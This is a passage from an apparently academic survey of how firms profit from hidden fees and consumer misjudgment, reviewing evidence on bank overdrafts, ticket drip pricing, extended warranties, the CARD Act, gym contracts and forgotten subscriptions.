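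The argument so far assumes that one bank's warning can educate every bank's customers. Heidhues and Kőszegi also consider the opposite case, in which one bank's confusing price list is enough to stop customers from understanding fees anywhere. Suppose the law forbids payments for opening an account, and every bank honestly charges $50 and earns nothing. One bank then introduces a "free" account with an $80 fee, and describes the fee in such complicated terms that customers give up on comparing fees. They see $0 against $50 and choose the free account, which earns the bank $30 per customer. Honest pricing therefore can't last. Banks couldn't keep hiding the fee if a single warning were enough to clear up the confusion and the account were worth $100. In 2018, Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no research on which case applies to which real market.

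In the case where confusion spreads, stronger competition makes it more likely, which matters for competition policy. A bank whose customers dislike switching can charge $80 openly, but a bank with many close rivals can get $80 only by confusing its customers. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite two models, by Carlin and by Chioveanu and Zhou, in which firms make their prices harder to understand as competition increases. Carlin considers this roughly consistent with the American market for S&P 500 index funds in the 1990s, where fees rose even as many new funds entered. This is thin evidence, because other changes in the market could also have raised fees.

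Confusing customers is also more profitable than educating them when each firm can influence only a few people. If a bank with a hidden fee could educate 50 of its rivals' customers, it would have to cut the fee to attract them, and it would lose income from all its existing customers who never noticed the fee. In an honest market, a bank that could confuse 50 people would give up nothing, because its other accounts earn nothing anyway. This difference exists only if the bank has to charge everyone the same price. If it could offer the 50 educated people a separate deal, educating them might be profitable, though Heidhues and Kőszegi report that nobody had studied this possibility.

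Firms that can charge people different prices can also aim their hidden fees at the naive. How they do it depends on how the customers differ. Suppose two people will borrow equally often on a credit card, but only one of them expects to. A bank can offer one card with no annual fee and high interest, and another with an annual fee and low interest, and the person who thinks she won't borrow will choose the high-interest card. If instead both people expect never to borrow and only one is right, they will choose the same card from any menu, so the bank needs other information to tell them apart, such as a record of past borrowing.

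Targeting naive customers doesn't always harm them. If half the customers are naive, the fee is $50, and every bank can recognize a naive customer, competition will cut her up-front price to zero. She then pays $50 in total instead of $75, because she no longer subsidizes the sophisticated customers. Their burden rises from $35 to $50.

If the fee is $80 and banks are banned from paying people to open accounts, banks profit from knowing which customers are naive. When they can't tell, they charge everyone $10 up front and break even. A naive customer then pays $90, of which $40 subsidizes someone else's account. When they can tell, her up-front price falls to zero and she pays $80. She gets back $10 of the $40 subsidy, and the bank keeps the other $30.

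Targeting can also let a hidden fee survive in a mostly sophisticated population. A $50 fee that costs $10 to avoid needs about 20 percent of the customers offered it to be naive. If only 5 percent of all customers are naive, the fee won't survive if a bank offers it to everyone, but it can survive if the bank picks out a group in which half are naive.

### What happened when firms revealed the price

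These models predict that firms have little reason to advertise a lower fee. Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Unshrouding* with a large Turkish bank whose "free" checking accounts charged 60 percent annual interest on overdrafts, or about $5 a month on every $100. Another version of the paper, *Unshrouding Effects on Demand for a Costly Add-on*, reports that the bank sent promotional text messages to 108,000 existing account holders. Some messages offered a large discount on the overdraft rate, while others mentioned that an overdraft was available but left out the price.

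People who received the discount offer used their overdrafts less, and the drop was larger when the bank also offered a discount on debit-card purchases or automatic bill payments. People told only that an overdraft was available used it more. A customer who already had the interest rate in mind should borrow more when it falls, so the discount message must have reminded people of a cost they had been overlooking. Alan and colleagues conclude that customers underestimate the cost of overdrafts and don't pay attention to it.

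A bank that advertised cheaper overdrafts would thus earn less on each one and also sell fewer, which fits the prediction that banks won't compete on this fee. But the experiment doesn't test the curse of debiasing itself, because no rival was trying to win the bank's customers, so none of them had to choose between an honest bank and a cheap one with a fee they could avoid. Both effects also faded soon after the messages stopped, so a rival that wanted to keep people alert to overdraft charges might have to keep paying for reminders.

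Online auctions test this differently, because a buyer can't avoid the shipping charge. *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay* describes 80 auctions that Hossain and Morgan ran, 40 for music CDs and 40 for Xbox games. They varied how the minimum total price was split between the opening bid and shipping. A CD might open at $4 with free shipping, or at $1 with $3 for shipping. Bidders who add the two together should bid a dollar less for every extra dollar of shipping, so the seller should earn the same either way. But *plus shipping and handling* (Morgan and Hossain, 2006) reports that a low opening bid with high shipping attracted more bidders and brought in more money, unless the shipping charge was excessive.

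This could mean that bidders overlook shipping, or that they notice it but treat it as a separate expense. To find out which, the two researchers ran further auctions in which they varied whether buyers could easily see the charge. The early version of *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* reports that high shipping raised revenue only when the charge was hidden. If buyers were keeping separate mental accounts, high shipping should have raised revenue even when they could easily see the charge, so the result points to inattention.

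Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010) also found, in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, that raising a hidden shipping charge increased sellers' revenue, and that the number of bidders didn't explain the increase. But sellers with low shipping charges earned more by disclosing them. The curse of debiasing doesn't apply here, because a buyer who learns about a high shipping charge can't avoid it and still buy from the same seller. She can save only by buying from someone who charges less, so a cheaper seller has good reason to tell her about the charge.

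Sellers may even have gained as a group when eBay began to display shipping fees prominently. High shipping charges stopped raising revenue, but the early version of the paper reports that average revenue seems to have risen after the change. The researchers didn't control when eBay made the change, so something else may have raised revenue. If the display was responsible, a marketplace could succeed in exposing fees where a single seller can't, because it can show everyone's charges at once and no seller looks expensive for mentioning them first.

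Firms have also profited from telling customers what a product costs to make. *Lifting the Veil* (Mohan, Buell and John, 2015) reports a field study and six laboratory experiments on when this disclosure benefits companies. Since the information doesn't help anyone avoid a charge, a company can publish it without teaching its customers to be less profitable.

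## How much do firms earn from hidden fees and extended warranties?

Overdrafts and extended warranties are add-ons, which people think about only after choosing a bank or a television, if at all. A bank customer may not notice an overdraft charge until she has paid it. A shopper who buys a warranty knows its price but may misjudge how often televisions break.

Firms can earn a lot from both. *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2012) reports that in 2006 British banks got more than 30 percent of their current-account revenue from charges on customers who ran out of money. *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes* (Abito and Salant, 2018) cites an estimate that Best Buy, an American electronics chain, earned almost half of its 2003 operating income from warranties. These figures alone don't prove exploitation. They could also reflect market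 power or a real wish for protection, and competition may return some of the money to customers through cheaper accounts and televisions.

### Credit cards in the 1980s

In *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market*, Ausubel (1991) found that major American card issuers earned three to five times the ordinary rate of return in banking from 1983 to 1988, even though some 4,000 firms issued cards and no regulation kept others out. He also found that interest rates on unpaid balances barely followed the banks' costs, although competition among that many lenders should have lowered rates whenever it became cheaper for banks to raise money.

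He blamed this partly on people who choose a card without considering that they will very probably pay interest on it. Someone who expects to clear her balance every month has no reason to prefer a card that charges 14 percent to one that charges 19. A bank that cuts its rate therefore attracts few new customers, and it earns less from those who already borrow.

The nuisance of changing cards can't easily explain high profits by itself, though it may let banks overcharge the customers they already have. People who knew they would borrow and be stuck with their card would compare interest rates before choosing one, so banks would have to compete for them then. The nuisance of switching therefore protects profits only if people misjudge their borrowing, or if something else prevents banks from competing for new customers.

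The legal scholar Todd Zywicki also thinks that switching cards is easy, but he argues in *The Economics of Credit Cards* that the market is competitive and cardholders behave rationally. He objects that Ausubel's account requires profits to persist where entry is easy, and people to stay irrational despite strong incentives to learn. He also thinks it measures competition far too narrowly. That complaint is fair when applied to interest rates, because banks can also compete on annual fees and rewards. But hard competition on those should have lowered profits, and Ausubel found that profits were high as well.

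The market may have been less competitive than the number of issuers suggests. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2024) describe the early card industry as a set of regional monopolies, which legal decisions later opened to limited competition. They estimate that this change was worth the equivalent of a one-time payment of $3,600 to the lowest-earning tenth of Americans, or about half their annual income, and $1,200 to the highest-earning tenth. If they are right, market power produced some of the profits that Ausubel found, and nobody knows how much of the rest came from borrowers' mistakes. The gains they measure came from a change in how lenders competed and didn't require cardholders to predict their own borrowing any better.

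### Free banking and the people who pay for it

Most British current accounts in 2006 had no monthly fee and no charge for ordinary payments, as long as the customer stayed in credit. If a payment exceeded her balance, the bank charged her about £23 on average for letting it through, or about £30 for refusing it. The fee for refusing a payment could push the account into overdraft and trigger a second charge.

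Armstrong and Vickers take these figures from a study by the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. Of every 100 accounts, 23 incurred such a charge that year, and about nine of those 23 incurred at least six. Roughly a third of the customers who paid anything paid more than £200, and about 1.4 million paid more than £500.

People with a lot of money in their accounts also helped pay for other customers' banking, by giving up interest. About half of the banks' revenue from current accounts came from investing customers' balances, on which the banks paid little or no interest. A literature review published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2014) finds some support for the idea that poorer customers who stay in credit gain at everyone else's expense. Customers who keep running out of money do badly, and Armstrong and Vickers think it plausible that they are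 poorer than average.

It is harder to show that customers were making a mistake. Only 5 percent said the charges had mattered when they chose a bank, and two-thirds didn't know how high the charges were, but a sensible person could give both answers if they never went overdrawn or thought all banks charged about the same. Better evidence comes from people who had paid the charges, about a quarter of whom said they hadn't known the charges existed. When asked why they had last gone over their limit, only 24 percent said they had overspent or had knowingly made a payment they couldn't cover. The rest mentioned an oversight, such as forgetting a payment or not checking the account.

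People may prefer to say they forgot than to admit they overspent. American research by Stango and Zinman, which Armstrong and Vickers cite, avoids this problem by looking at what customers could have done instead. The median customer who paid any overdraft fees could have avoided 62 percent of them by paying in another way. An internal document from a British bank predicted that raising overdraft charges would hurt its marketing less than changing the interest it paid on balances, because customers were less likely to see the charges.

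More than half the customers in the British survey said they would like their bank to refuse any debit-card payment that would take them into an unarranged overdraft. No bank seems to have offered this at the time. Armstrong and Vickers suggest that customers were too optimistic to look for such an account when they chose a bank, and that banks earned a lot from the overdrafts. Because the up-front price was already zero and could not go lower, banks could keep some of that money. Customers also rarely left; only 13 percent had changed banks in the previous five years.

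### Showing the fee at the last moment

StubHub, an American ticket resale website, charged buyers about 15 percent on top of the seller's price. Unlike an overdraft charge, this fee was unavoidable for buyers. From January 2014, StubHub included the fee in the prices it showed on the first page. In August 2015, it tested whether doing so was losing it money. For about ten days, a randomly chosen half of its American visitors did not see the fee until the checkout page. Both groups could buy the same tickets at the same total prices, and everybody saw the total before paying.

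*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with several million visitors to a ticket site. Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21 percent more than those who saw it earlier. They were 14 percent more likely to buy something, and those who bought spent about 5 percent more on average. They were also more likely to choose seats in the first few rows.

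More than a quarter of the extra revenue came from higher spending per purchase. That understates how much showing the fee late changed people's choices, because it also drew in buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Those buyers probably chose cheaper tickets, which would lower the average. Among people who would have bought a ticket anyway, spending probably rose by more than 5 percent.

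Many visitors noticed the fee. Those who saw it late were 19 percent more likely to click on a ticket, but 45 percent less likely to buy it once they reached the checkout. Suppose someone who wants to spend $100 picks a $100 ticket, then finds that it costs $115 with the fee. She could look for one listed at $87, which would cost about $100 in total, but that takes time, and she may already want the better seat. If she had allowed for the fee from the start, seeing it late wouldn't have changed her choice.

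Visitors who had been to the site at least ten times before also spent more when they saw the fee late, but by 15 percent rather than about 21. Buyers who saw the fee late were slightly less likely than other buyers to have stopped using StubHub a year later.

An experiment that splits visitors into groups can go wrong if people switch from a phone to a laptop and end up in the other group, or if one group buys the best tickets before the other gets to them. StubHub avoided both problems in a smaller test in 2012, when it showed the fee early for 33 of 99 soccer matches and late for the rest. People were about 12 percent less likely to buy when they saw the fee early. With so few matches, this difference could be chance, but it agrees with the later result. But a study of a German cinema chain found no such effect. When the chain showed its surcharge for 3D films late, more people began to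 buy a ticket but more gave up at the checkout, so the two effects cancelled out.

StubHub had shown its fees upfront for a year and a half when a 2015 test measured how much revenue it was losing by doing so. After the test, it moved the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. Steven Tadelis, one of the researchers, says in *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021) that he can't think of a good reason for any country to allow the practice. The experiment tracked spending and did not measure whether people regretted their purchases, but it is hard to see how buyers gain from learning the full price later.

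### A $90 warranty on a $400 television

Abito and Salant studied the sales records of a large American electronics retailer from 1998 to 2004. About 27 percent of people who bought a television also bought an extended warranty. The average television cost $400 and the average warranty about $90. Roughly 7 in 100 televisions needed a repair within three or four years. Even if every repair cost as much as a new television, repairs would average only $28 per customer. The retailer paid commissions to its staff and shared revenue with the companies that provided the warranties. Abito and Salant estimate that it kept about 46 percent of the warranty price as profit.

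Judging by their purchases, buyers treat a 5 percent chance of a breakdown as if it were about 13 percent. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that a repair costs as much as a new television. If buyers expect a repair to cost half as much, then paying what they do for warranties means they are treating the chance as about 25 percent.

Survey answers give a similar figure. Abito and Salant asked about 1,000 people online to imagine that they had just bought a $600 television. Some had to guess the chance that it would need a repair within three years. Their average guess was 13 to 15 percent, and half of them would have paid $50 or more for a warranty. Others were first told to imagine that an expert friend had put the chance at 5 percent, and their median offer was $25. If each repair cost as much as the television, the average repair cost at that 5 percent chance would be $30, slightly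 more than they offered.

Abito and Salant then calculated that if buyers knew the true failure rates, the retailer would sell over 90 percent fewer warranties and lose over 90 percent of its profit from them, while the price would fall by only 4 percent. The Consumers Council of Canada's *Consumers and Product Insurance Purchase Decisions* (2020) also found that better-informed consumers are generally less likely to buy this kind of protection. The experiment suggests that information changes people's minds. The report's finding alone wouldn't show this, since people who read up on warranties may differ in other ways.

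### Do buyers just dislike risk?

People reasonably pay more for home insurance than they expect to claim, because a fire could ruin them. Someone who buys a warranty for her television may also be willing to pay extra for protection against a loss.

This explanation is hard to accept because a $400 loss is small. Suppose she knows that the chance of a breakdown is 7 percent and pays $90 purely because she dislikes risk. The standard formula for someone whose attitude to risk doesn't depend on her wealth then implies that she would also refuse a coin toss that would lose her $115 on tails and win her a billion dollars on heads. (The formula gives a change of x dollars the utility −e^(−rx), and only an r of about 0.006 or more makes the warranty worth $90 to her. At that level, losing $115 lowers her utility by more than any prize could raise it.) Few people are this cautious in the rest of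 their lives. Abito and Salant mention a similar finding by Sydnor about home insurance. Many customers paid $100 to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500, but fewer than 5 percent of them made a claim, so the lower deductible saved them less than $25 on average.

Comparing products at different prices is another way to tell whether buyers dislike risk or overestimate the chance of failure. Someone might pay $60 to insure a $400 television with a 5 percent chance of breaking because she thinks the chance is 15 percent, or because she knows it is 5 percent but strongly dislikes risk. For a $600 television with the same failure rate, she would pay $90 if she has the chance wrong, which is 15 percent of the price. If she dislikes risk, she would pay about $101, because a large loss bothers her more than in proportion to its size. Abito and Salant compared televisions with equal failure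 rates and different prices. They found that willingness to pay rose at the slower rate, in proportion to price, and estimated that risk aversion was close to zero.

People could also know the true chance of failure and still give it too much weight. To test this, Abito and Salant told about 900 more people that the failure rate was 5 percent and asked what they would pay to insure a $600 or $1,000 television. Their answers were consistent with a perceived failure rate of 6.3 percent, so most of the error disappeared once people knew the rate. But nobody in these experiments was spending real money, and a failure rate from a hypothetical friend may influence people more than one on a shop label.

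An earlier paper, *How Do People Value Extended Warranties?* (Huysentruyt and Read, 2008), also found that people greatly overestimate how often products break and what repairs cost, but these errors didn't fully explain who wanted a warranty. Buyers seemed to care about how bad a breakdown would be while ignoring how likely it was, and the peace of mind they expected was the best predictor of whether they would buy. Someone who pays for peace of mind may be getting what she wants. But if learning one number halves what people will pay for it, much of their worry must have depended on not knowing that number.

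### Why the shop can charge so much

Shops advertise the price of a television but usually not the price of its warranty. Best Buy trained its staff to bring up the warranty only after the customer had settled on a television. By then, comparing warranties would mean going to another shop and starting again. Abito and Salant quote a 2003 investigation by Britain's Competition Commission, which found that fewer than half of warranty buyers had planned to buy one before they went into the shop.

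This gives each shop power over its customers no matter how many rivals it has. Suppose every shop charges $60 for a warranty, and a shopper values the time and trouble of visiting another shop at $20. A shop can raise its price to $79 without losing anyone to a rival, because the $19 she would save by leaving is less than the $20 of trouble. The other shops can do the same, and once they all charge $79, each can go up to $98. They stop at the price a monopolist would choose, because above it too many people would go without a warranty. Shoppers can't prevent this even if they expect it, because no shop advertises a lower price.

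Limited competition therefore explains most of the high price, while misjudged breakdowns explain most of the sales. Abito and Salant work out what would happen if either problem went away:

| | Buyers overestimate breakdowns | Buyers know the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shop has its customers to itself | About 30 percent or more buy, and consumers lose overall | About 5 percent buy, and consumers gain |
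| Competition brings the price down to cost | More than twice as many buy, and consumers lose even more | About 10 percent buy, and consumers gain the most |

Making warranties cheaper without correcting the mistake would hurt consumers, because many more people would buy warranties worth less to them than even the lower price. Doing both would benefit American consumers by about $140 million a year, with over 95 percent of the gain coming from correcting the mistake. The Competition Commission had proposed that shops display the warranty's price next to the product's price, but on these estimates, displaying the failure rate would do more good.

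All of this assumes that shops don't return their warranty profits to buyers through cheaper televisions. Abito and Salant compared 40 television prices from 2003 at Best Buy, which sold warranties, and Target, which didn't. Best Buy's were 0.4 percent higher on average, a difference well within the margin of error. Forty prices is a small sample, but they also point out that manufacturers penalized retailers for selling or advertising televisions below set prices. Those penalties would have acted as a price floor and let retailers keep their warranty profits.

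Salespeople also seem to increase warranty sales. The retailer charged almost the same prices online, but only about 4 percent of online purchases included a warranty, compared with nearly 30 percent in its shops. After accounting for differences in customers and products, the figures are 12 percent online and 29 percent in shops. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that salespeople alarm customers by mentioning breakdowns they hadn't thought about, then press them to decide. Some customers later change their minds about the warranty alone, and about a third of returned warranties came back without the product.

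### What happened when the law cut the fees

In 2009 the United States passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act. From February 2010, banks could charge an over-limit fee only to cardholders who had agreed to such fees in advance, and only once per billing cycle. Further limits on fees followed in August. Critics predicted that banks would recover the money by raising interest rates or lending less.

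Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American card banks. The law didn't apply to small-business cards, so the researchers compared how fees and interest changed on consumer and business cards between 2008 and 2012. Fees and interest on the two types of card had moved in parallel before the law. The comparison should remove the effects of changes that affected all borrowers, such as the aftermath of the financial crisis.

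On consumer cards, fees fell by 1.6 percent of the amount borrowed, or about $23 per account per year. At that rate, Americans would save $11.9 billion a year on the $744 billion they then owed on credit cards. Most of the savings went to people with weaker credit records. Those with a credit score below 660 saved about $58 per account per year, and the rest saved less than $8. *New Evidence on the Effects of Credit Card Regulations* (2014), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that fee revenue from borrowers with scores below 620 fell by more than half.

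Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks had raised interest rates to make up for the lost fees, even on new accounts, where they had more freedom to change the terms. Credit limits and borrowing didn't fall either. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through interest, though they can't rule out a recovery of up to 61 percent. Even at 61 percent, borrowers would have kept about $4.6 billion a year. Because the study compared consumer cards with business cards, it would have missed a bank that raised rates on both. Its two years of data are also too short to show whether some lenders eventually left the market.

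If banks recovered little of the fee revenue they lost under the CARD Act, customers can't have been paying full attention to the fees before the law. Otherwise they would have responded to a fee cut exactly as they would to an equal cut in interest. Competition also can't have been returning all the fee revenue to customers, or banks would have had to raise other prices to survive. The CARD Act study is therefore some of the best evidence that card issuers were keeping money from hidden fees.

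The same law also tried to change borrowers' behavior. It required every monthly statement to show how long it would take to pay off the debt with only minimum payments, and the monthly payment needed to clear it in three years. The share of accounts paying at the three-year rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. This saved borrowers at most $57 million a year in interest, less than 0.5 percent of what they saved from the law's limits on fees.

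Requiring consent before a customer gets an automatic overdraft protects her partly because she doesn't think about the fee. Armstrong and Vickers compare opt-out and opt-in overdrafts. A naive customer doesn't expect to need an overdraft, so she won't opt out if she gets one by default. For the same reason, she won't opt in if she has to ask for one, and the bank then can't charge her for using it. However, her card may be refused at an awkward moment, and banks might switch to charging for the refusal.

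Since 2010, American banks have needed this kind of consent before charging for overdrafts on debit-card purchases and cash withdrawals. According to the FCA's 2014 review, free accounts became much rarer in the United States as regulators put pressure on banks, so some of the cost seems to have fallen on other customers. In December 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have pushed the largest banks to cut most overdraft fees to $5 or to a level that covers their costs. Congress cancelled the rule in the spring of 2025, before it took effect. At about the same time, a court threw out the bureau's $8 cap on most credit-card late fees.

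Britain went further on overdrafts. In its *High-cost Credit Review* (2018), the FCA worried that new rules could shift costs between customers, affect other account services and leave some people without credit, but it later decided that overdrafts needed fundamental reform anyway. Since April 2020, banks have had to price overdrafts through a single annual interest rate, without fixed daily or monthly fees, and can't charge more for an unarranged overdraft than for an arranged one. A 2023 EU consumer credit directive, which covers overdrafts, requires governments to prevent excessive borrowing costs, for instance by capping them. The national rules implementing it are due to apply from November 20, 2026.

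Governments have also acted against fees revealed late in a ticket purchase. Canada banned them, and in 2019 its Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million for misleading customers with them. Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over hidden fees in August 2024, according to Deceptive Design, a website that tracks manipulative web pages. In May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission rule began requiring American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices. A British law with the same aim, which covers most consumer sales, had taken effect a month earlier. EU law has long released buyers from extra charges that a seller doesn't disclose before the sale, but a fee that first appears at checkout can meet that requirement. Separate EU rules against misleading sales practices may still prohibit it. The American rule requires StubHub to include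 its fees in the prices it shows, as it did in 2014, so ticket buyers don't have to learn to add the 15 percent themselves.

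## How do gyms and subscription sellers profit from misjudged and forgotten payments?

A gym can disclose all its prices and still profit from its members' mistakes, because they misjudge their own behaviour. Someone who joins in January knows that membership costs $80 a month, but she has to guess how often she will go and how soon she will cancel if she stops going.

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, compared what people signed up for with what they did. They had the billing records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, and because staff swiped a card at every visit, they also knew how often each member came. Two of the clubs offered these contracts:

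| Contract | Full price | If the member does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $70 to $85 a month | It renews |
| Annual | Ten monthly fees for twelve months | It expires |
| Pay per visit | $12 a visit, or $100 for ten | She pays nothing more |

Members who paid over $70 a month came about 4.3 times a month. In their first six months they paid more than $17 a visit on average, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and four out of five would have saved money with passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss compared with buying passes was $614, out of $1,423 spent. Members who started on the annual contract lost nothing on average over their whole membership, partly because that contract expired automatically.

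These losses apply only to the minority who paid full price. Employers subsidized many of the others, and monthly members overall paid an average of only about $10 a visit. The $614 estimate is also correct only if people would have gone just as often with a pass. Some would have gone less, because each visit with a pass uses up $10, while visits are free once the monthly fee is paid. If the free visits got them to exercise more, part of the $614 paid for extra exercise they wanted.

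The monthly contract costs a fifth more than the annual one over a full year, but it lets the member leave early. Yet monthly members tended to stay longer. About 40 percent of annual members were still enrolled after their first year, and comparable monthly members were 17 percent more likely to be, even though annual members had gone to the gym more often in their first few months. A year later, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Full-price monthly members who canceled waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit to do so, which cost them $187. One in five waited at least four months.

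### Could the members have had good reasons?

Risk aversion doesn't explain well why members choose a flat fee. The fee protects them from a large bill in a busy month, but eight visits on passes cost only $80. Someone cautious enough to worry about that sum would have to be absurdly cautious about larger ones, as with the television warranty. Risk aversion also can't explain why people kept paying after they stopped going.

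Convenience doesn't explain much more. A ten-visit pass takes one short form and works like a membership card at the door. The flat fee would make sense only if members would pay more than $70 to avoid the few minutes spent on the form. Some people may hate paying per visit, which could also make them slow to cancel, but that wouldn't explain why monthly members stay longer than annual members, who also avoided paying per visit.

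Forgetfulness explains late cancellation. But people who know they are forgetful should choose the contract that expires, and about nine in ten chose the one that renews. DellaVigna and Malmendier think sales pressure could account for most of what they found. One group knew about the alternative, because a health insurer had told its members in writing that they could have either a discount on membership or visits at $6 each. The 1,566 who took a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit.

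Commitment is a more serious alternative explanation. Someone with present bias, who gives extra weight to immediate effort, may know that she will be tempted to stay at home. She might choose to pay a flat fee so that a charge at the door doesn't add to the temptation. That would explain the $17 visits, but it doesn't explain the late cancellations.

Suppose cancelling takes $15 worth of effort, and a member who hardly goes any more would save $1 for every day she cancelled sooner. Waiting until tomorrow would then cost her $16, the effort plus the lost dollar. If she gives the future only 0.7 of the weight she gives the present, that feels like $11.20, against $15 for cancelling now. So she puts it off, and the next day she makes the same comparison. A naif never notices this pattern, while a sophisticate does and cancels before the delay gets expensive. DellaVigna and Malmendier let the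 effort vary a little from day to day and calculated how long each would wait. With a weight of 0.7, the naif waits more than 60 days on average, which is about what the clubs' records show. A sophisticate waits less than 15 days, even if she gives the future only half its weight, and someone with no present bias waits at most about ten.

Their calculation treats the fee as building up daily, but a member who cancelled by the 10th of the month owed nothing further, so she could wait for the next deadline at no cost. Waiting for the deadline might justify a delay of up to one month, but not 2.3 months.

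The sophisticate should also be able to predict how often she will go to the gym. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall how many visits they expected to make the next month, and the average answer was 9.5. Members of the three clubs averaged 4.2, but they were different people, and nobody counted how often the 48 went. Later experiments asked gym-goers for a forecast and then recorded their visits. Acland and Levy (2015) found that their subjects greatly overestimated how often they would go. Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people contracts under which they would lose money unless they went often enough. Many accepted, but about half of those also accepted a contract under which they would lose money unless they stayed away. Some of the apparent wish for commitment may therefore be confusion about the offer.

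DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that members were too optimistic about how often they would go to the gym and how promptly they would cancel. Overconfidence about either their self-control or their efficiency at handling chores could explain both errors. If a single cause does explain both, the members who overpaid most per visit should also have been the slowest to cancel, and they were, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.19.

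### Why visits are free

In a 2004 model, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that a gym earns the most from such members by charging a flat fee and little or nothing per visit. A simplified version with numbers shows why.

Suppose each visit brings a member $10 worth of better health later and costs the gym $2. The effort of going is equivalent to losing up to $1 on one day of a 30-day month, between $1 and $2 on another, and so on up to $30. If visits are free, she expects to go on the ten days when the effort is below $10, because going is worthwhile on those days. But when each day comes, present bias halves the weight she gives to the later benefit, so she goes only on the five days when the effort is below $5. Each dollar the gym charges per visit reduces both her expected and her actual visits by one a month.

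She will pay up front what she expects her visits to be worth, minus the effort of making them. If visits are free, she expects to make ten, worth $5 each on average, so she will pay $50 a month. If each visit costs $2, she expects to make eight, worth $4 each on average after the charge, so she will pay $32 a month.

| | $32 a month and $2 a visit | $50 a month and free visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by a member who keeps to her plan | 8 | 10 |
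| Gym's profit from her | $32 | $30 |
| Visits by a member who overestimates herself | 3 | 5 |
| Gym's profit from her | $32 | $40 |

If members keep to their plans, the gym should charge them what a visit costs. Making visits free would raise the monthly fee by $18, but the gym would lose $16 in visit charges and spend $4 on two extra visits. With members who overestimate themselves, the fee still rises by $18, because they are thinking of ten visits. The gym loses only $6 in charges and again spends $4. (It would earn even more by paying them up to $3 a visit, except that people could swipe their cards and go home.)

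A sophisticate with the same present bias would also like free visits, since they get her to the gym twice more each month. But she knows she will go only five times, so she would pay at most $37.50. The naif who pays $50 is $12.50 worse off than if she had never joined. Competition can return the overpayment to customers, as it did with the hidden fee in the bank example. If many identical gyms compete, visits stay free and the monthly fee falls to $10, the gym's cost of providing five visits. The naif then comes out $27.50 ahead, compared with $19.50 if she paid $2 per visit and no monthly fee. In a competitive market, the flat fee is good for her because free visits get her to go more often, though she doesn't realize she needs that incentive.

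Real gyms use such contracts. Of 97 clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that had no charge per visit and renewed until the member cancelled. Their model also predicts automatic renewal with some small obstacle to cancelling. The industry had many owners, and 82 of the clubs sold single visits or passes, so members had alternatives. But without figures on what a member costs a club, we can't tell how much of the money from members' mistakes competition made clubs give back.

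### Subscriptions that people forget

An unused streaming or software subscription is easier to forget than an unused gym membership because the subscriber has no membership card in their wallet, only a line on a bank statement. Researchers can estimate how many people pay for services they no longer want by studying what happens when a payment card expires and the subscriber has to decide whether to continue. When a bank replaces the card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

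Einav, Klopack and Mahoney's *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) uses records from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services, whose names are confidential. The subscribers all had their card replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. About 2 percent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card replacement. People might have moved the subscription to another card while they waited for the new one, but their spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level, so they hadn't abandoned the account.

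Einav and colleagues tried two explanations for why people otherwise stay. In the first, inattentive subscribers have only some chance each month of thinking about the subscription, and when they do, they cancel if it is worth less to them than it costs. The estimated chance averaged 18 percent. At that rate, someone who permanently stops wanting a $10 service would pay for another four and a half months, or about $46. At the service with the least attentive subscribers, where the chance was 4.5 percent, that person would pay for another 21 months.

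In the second explanation, subscribers think about the subscription every month but find cancelling a nuisance. When their payment card is replaced, they instead have to make an effort to stay subscribed.

| | Inattention | Switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue, average of ten services | 87 percent | 120 percent |
| Range across services | 14 to 230 percent | 17 to 259 percent |
| Extra revenue removed by a forced choice every six months | 45 percent | 48 percent |

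Revenue roughly doubles by both averages, but they use different baselines. The first compares real subscribers with people who cancel as soon as they want to. The second compares them with people who must make an effort every month to keep the service, some of whom would leave even though they still liked it. The second average, 120 percent, therefore overstates what sellers earn from unwanted subscriptions.

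Inattention and the nuisance of cancelling both explain the cancellations well, and the data can't settle which explanation is right. Einav and colleagues lean towards inattention, on evidence they call circumstantial. If nuisance were the explanation, then for three of the services it would have to be at least three times as large as the typical new subscriber's monthly gain from the service, which is hard to believe. They also cite a survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their subscription spending. People who had taken cash advances on their cards, an expensive way to borrow, were less attentive than others, so forgotten payments may fall more heavily on those who manage money badly.

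All these estimates are based on people who had already subscribed. Einav and colleagues assume that subscribers did not foresee their own inertia when they signed up, or at least did not act on it. If some people don't subscribe because they know they will forget to cancel, automatic renewal drives away potential customers who never appear in the seller's records.

### Readers who knew they would forget

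Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for those missing customers. In 2018 a large European newspaper offered about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall a trial subscription of two or four weeks, either free or for €0.99. It randomly offered some readers a trial that would become a paid subscription unless they cancelled, and others a trial that would end automatically. The regular price eventually rose to €34.99 a month, and readers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

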